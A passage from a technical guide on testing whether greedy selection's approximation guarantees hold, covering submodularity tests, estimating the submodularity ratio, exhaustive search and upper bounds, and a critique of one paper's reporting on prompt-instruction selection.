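For larger ground sets, one can draw a set S and two items i and j outside it at random, then evaluate the function on S, S ∪ {i}, S ∪ {j} and S ∪ {i, j}. If adding an item lowers the value, the function isn't monotone. If the marginal gain from adding j is larger after i has been added than before, the function isn't submodular.

A random sample with no violations doesn't prove that a function is submodular. If a fraction p of all squares violate submodularity, 300 random squares will miss every violation with probability (1 − p)^300, which is below 5% once p exceeds 1%. So 300 squares without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of all squares violate submodularity. But 49 regions have 2^49 subsets, or about 563 trillion, and 1% of their squares is more than a quadrillion, so the function could still have that many violations, while the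 theorem assumes there are none.

The result also applies only to the kinds of sets that were sampled. A uniformly random subset of 49 regions has about a four-in-a-billion chance of containing five or fewer, so uniform sampling would almost never test the small sets that greedy selection builds. A better method is to choose the size of S first, from zero up to twice the number of picks, and then choose its members.

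Noise can create false violations. If each of the four values has an independent standard error of one point, their combination has a standard error of two points, and a modular function will appear to violate submodularity about half the time. The remedy is to re-evaluate the worst squares with fresh data and count only those that still fail.

Greedy selection provides another test without extra gain computations, because it already computes every candidate's gain at every step. If a candidate's gain grows from one step to the next, the objective violates submodularity. Smola detected the growing gains in explained variance this way.

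### How hard submodularity is to test

A function is ε-far from submodular if making it submodular would require changing at least a fraction ε of its values. In *Is submodularity testable?*, Seshadhri and Vondrák (2010) proved that checking random squares can expose every such function, but for a fixed ε, the number of squares their proof requires grows as 2 to the power of a multiple of √n log n, where n is the number of items. They also constructed a function with exactly one violated square that becomes submodular only if 2^(n/2) values change.

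*Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (Palit and Yoshida, November 2026) shows that no test can do much better. When ε is below one in 100 million, every test needs at least 2^(√n/5) evaluations, even if it can choose each set based on earlier results and is allowed to be wrong sometimes. That is about 53 trillion evaluations for the 52,000 training examples in *Add-One-In*, but fewer than three for 49 regions, so the theorem places no practical limit on tests for small ground sets.

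The non-submodular functions behind this result would barely affect greedy selection, because each differs from a submodular function by only 2^(1−n), on a quarter of all sets. The difficulty is in certifying exact submodularity, which the 63% theorem requires.

Large average deviations are easier to detect. Blais and Bommireddi (2016) proved in *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, the number of evaluations needed to detect such deviations doesn't depend on n. But a small average deviation doesn't mean the guarantee applies, because sets of up to five regions make up such a tiny share of all subsets that a function could take any values on them and still pass the test.

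Monotonicity is much easier to test than submodularity and takes on the order of n²/ε evaluations. Seshadhri and Vondrák explain that a function that is far from monotone must decrease for a substantial share of single-element additions, so random sampling will find some of these decreases.

### 4. Estimate γ

One can estimate the submodularity ratio γ of a monotone objective by repeatedly drawing a set S and a group of up to k other items, then dividing the sum of the items' separate gains by their joint gain. The smallest ratio in the sample is the estimate.

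An estimate of γ from sampled sets and groups can be too high but not too low, because γ is the smallest ratio over all sets and groups, and the sample may miss it. When it does, using the estimate in 1 − e^(−γ) overstates the guarantee.

An estimate of γ from sampled groups can overstate the guarantee. *KITE* describes its estimates as "useful certificates of near-optimality", but on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the smallest sampled ratio was 0.395 for groups of up to 5 examples and 0.908 for groups of up to 30. Groups of up to 30 include all groups of up to 5, so the true γ for 30 is at most 0.395. The formula therefore gives a guarantee of at most 33%, rather than the 60% implied by the larger estimate.

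*Greed is Still Good* (2018) proved that a polynomial number of evaluations of the objective isn't always enough to determine γ. A guarantee requires a proved lower limit on γ, such as the m/M bound from Elenberg and colleagues for models that refit their coefficients. *Sum of Squares Submodularity* (2025) computes lower limits by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, and more computation can tighten them. This method requires an explicit formula for the objective, and a neural network's score rarely has one.

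Sampling is still useful for finding complementary items. A targeted search is more likely to find them than random draws. The search can start from the sets that greedy selection visited and look for pairs or triples of items whose individual gains are small but whose joint gain is large.

### 5. Compare greedy selection with exhaustive search

Exhaustive search gives the exact ratio of the greedy value to the best value, without assuming monotonicity or submodularity. It can also take less time than computing the constants in the theorems. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* reports an experiment on choosing ten films from 20, in which finding the best set took 3.4 seconds and computing the curvature took 75 seconds.

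Reducing the number of picks is a better way to make the search feasible than drawing a small random pool. A random 15 of 128 items has only a 1.3% chance of containing any particular complementary pair, so greedy selection may look good only because the difficult cases are missing. Searching all 341,376 triples from the full pool keeps every pair. Smola tested three picks this way, using full score tables.

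The ratio applies to that instance, number of picks and set of scores. Repeating the search on many images or tasks shows how much the ratio varies, but doesn't prove a limit for a new image or task.

### 6. Compute an upper bound for the instance

When exhaustive search takes too much computation, the marginal gains of the items not selected by the greedy method can give an upper bound on the value of the best set. If f is monotone and submodular, no set of k items can have a value greater than the current set's value plus the sum of the k largest remaining gains. This follows from the first two steps of the 63% theorem's proof.

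In the three-prompt example, greedy selection takes A and B, which reveal five failures, and C would add one more. No pair can therefore reveal more than 5 + 1 = 6, so the greedy pair has at least 5/6, or 83%, of the best value. Here that is the exact ratio. (For a circuit under a monotone condition, blocking sets similarly provide a lower bound on size.)

The bound holds at any set, including the empty one, but only if the objective is monotone and submodular. In the earlier example, items a and b are worth 0.1 each alone and 1 together, and c adds 0.15 to any set. For two picks, the bound at the empty set is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. Greedy selection also reaches 0.25, so the bound would imply that its choice is optimal, but a and b together are worth 1.

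Dividing the sum of the gains by a proved lower limit on γ corrects the bound. In this example γ is 0.2, so the bound rises to 1.25 and certifies 20% of the optimum. An estimate of γ from sampling doesn't work, because it makes the bound too low.

No value of γ corrects a failure of monotonicity. In the earlier example, every set containing one particular item has value 2. Once greedy selection picks that item, no other item adds anything, so the bound is also 2, although ten of the other items are together worth 10.

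*Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* gives a tighter upper bound, called DUAL, for monotone submodular functions. Suppose ten prompts all reveal the same ten failures, another 90 reveal one unique failure each, and we can choose ten prompts. Adding the ten largest individual values gives a bound of 100. DUAL limits the first ten prompts' contribution to the ten failures they reveal together, so its bound is 10 + 9 = 19, which is the true maximum. After sorting the items, DUAL needs only one pass through them.

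On eight data sets, DUAL showed that greedy selection almost always reached more than 85% of the optimum and often more than 95%. On one of them, an exact solver showed that greedy selection reached more than 99%, which is higher than DUAL could certify. These results suggest that greedy selection usually does far better than 63% when the objective is monotone and submodular, but they don't extend to objectives without those properties.

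### 7. Try other searches

If another method finds a better set, that is direct evidence against the greedy set being near-optimal. For example, if the other set is worth 6 and the greedy set is worth 5, the greedy set has at most about 83% of the best value.

- Backward greedy starts with everything and removes the least useful item until k remain. It can keep complementary items that forward selection misses. In the example with a, b and c, it removes c first and keeps the best pair.
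- Local search swaps a selected item for an unselected one whenever this raises the value. In the prompt example, replacing A with C raises the count from five to six.
- Random restarts begin with different first items and complete each set greedily.

Even if none of these finds a better set, one may still exist. In *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, local search gave almost the same results as greedy selection, so agreement between the two is weak evidence when nothing else is known about the objective.

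### A model of good reporting

Spangher and colleagues state in the main text that their objective, a prompt's score on a task, is neither monotone nor submodular, and they don't claim a classical guarantee. They measure how far the objective departs from submodularity by comparing the sum of the instructions' separate gains with their joint gain for each prefix the search tried.

| Benchmark | Prefixes | Sum of separate gains divided by joint gain | Score reached | Upper bound if γ = 1 | Upper bound if γ = 0.25 |
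|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 39 | 2 to 9, median 6.3 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47 | 2 to 25, median 11.6 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 31 | 3 to 61, median 20 | Not used for a bound | None | None |

The paper estimates γ at about 1 because no prefix had a value greater than the sum of its parts' individual values. It also describes a sampler that takes the minimum over 400 random pairs of sets, but says the estimate comes from the prefixes.

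The evidence for this estimate is weaker than the large ratios suggest. The test used gains over the starting prompt, but the upper bound requires the ratio at the final prompt. The prefixes also contained only instructions that helped on their own, so the test excluded pairs that help only together. Spangher and colleagues looked for such pairs on another benchmark, HoVer, and found none among 120 random pairs of rejected instructions. At 95% confidence, up to 2.5% of pairs of rejected instructions could still help, and they did not test triples.

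Noise could also produce large ratios. Each separate gain came from a single scoring pass over 100 items. If every instruction were useless, many would still show a positive gain by chance, and the search would select those. Their separate gains would add up to a large number, while their joint gain would stay near zero. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge the noise in these ratios. Two further selection runs on the HoVer pool scored 0.539 and 0.541, compared with 0.572 for the original run.

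The upper bounds have a more basic problem. Removing some instructions raised the score (3% of those in the HotpotQA prompt and 4% in the IFBench prompt), which violates monotonicity. Spangher and colleagues respond that the bounds apply to an idealized objective, which gives each set the value of its best subset. But that objective has the same maximum as the original, and a bound on it would have to be calculated from its own gains, which the search didn't measure. The figure of 0.710 therefore shows that no small group of leftover instructions looked valuable when each was added alone, but it doesn't show that 0.710 is the limit. Spangher and colleagues call such figures a diagnostic and not a certificate.

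Their results for a different objective show why a γ measured on one task can't be used for another. For nine scoring rubrics with 4 to 14 criteria each, they measured how much a subset of the criteria revealed about the overall judgment. The values of γ were between 0.13 and 0.41, which would guarantee that greedy selection reaches only 12% to 34% of the optimum.

The reporting is worth copying even where the evidence is limited. The appendix lists the conditions that may fail: submodularity, monotonicity, exact scores and the absence of a binding size limit. It calls results "certified" only for pools of at most 15 instructions, where the method scores every subset, and calls other results "measured". Even the certified results are exact only for the test items used. All six benchmark pools had more than 15 instructions, so none of the benchmark results is certified.

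### What to do after a failed check

One option is to replace the objective with one that is monotone and submodular, such as using facility location instead of the average distance between prompts. The guarantee then applies to the new objective, so the user still has to test whether optimizing it improves results on the original goal.

Another option is to change the algorithm. Random greedy suits a non-negative submodular objective that isn't monotone. If items are complementary, picking more of them or trying every possible first pick can help. For an objective that subtracts an additive cost from a monotone value, *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) gives a method that tries decreasing guesses for γ and keeps the best set. Its guarantee is nearly as good as if γ were known, but a user who doesn't know γ still can't state the guarantee as a percentage.

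The simplest choice is to keep greedy selection and report it as a heuristic, as the current version of LiMA does. Held-out results and comparisons with other algorithms, including exhaustive search on small problems, can then justify using it.

The sentences below, with invented figures, match each kind of evidence to a claim it supports.

| Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Proof of both properties | "The objective is monotone, submodular and zero on the empty set, so greedy selection reaches at least 63% of its best value for this set size." |
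| Proved lower limit on γ | "The objective is monotone and zero on the empty set, and we prove that γ is at least 0.5, so greedy selection reaches at least 39% of its best value." |
| Clean sample of squares | "We found no violations in 300 random squares, which limits the violation rate to about 1% at 95% confidence but does not establish submodularity." |
| Sampled estimate of γ | "The lowest ratio in 400 samples was 0.7, and the true γ may be lower." |
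| Exhaustive search | "On 50 images, greedy selection averaged 97% of the best score that any three regions could reach." |
| Upper bound, with both properties proved | "The remaining gains show that our suite reveals at least 83% as many failure types as the best suite of the same size from this pool." |
| Other searches | "Local search and 100 random restarts found no better set, although one may exist." |
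| A confirmed violation of monotonicity | "Adding a region can lower the score, so we claim no approximation guarantee and use greedy selection as a heuristic." |
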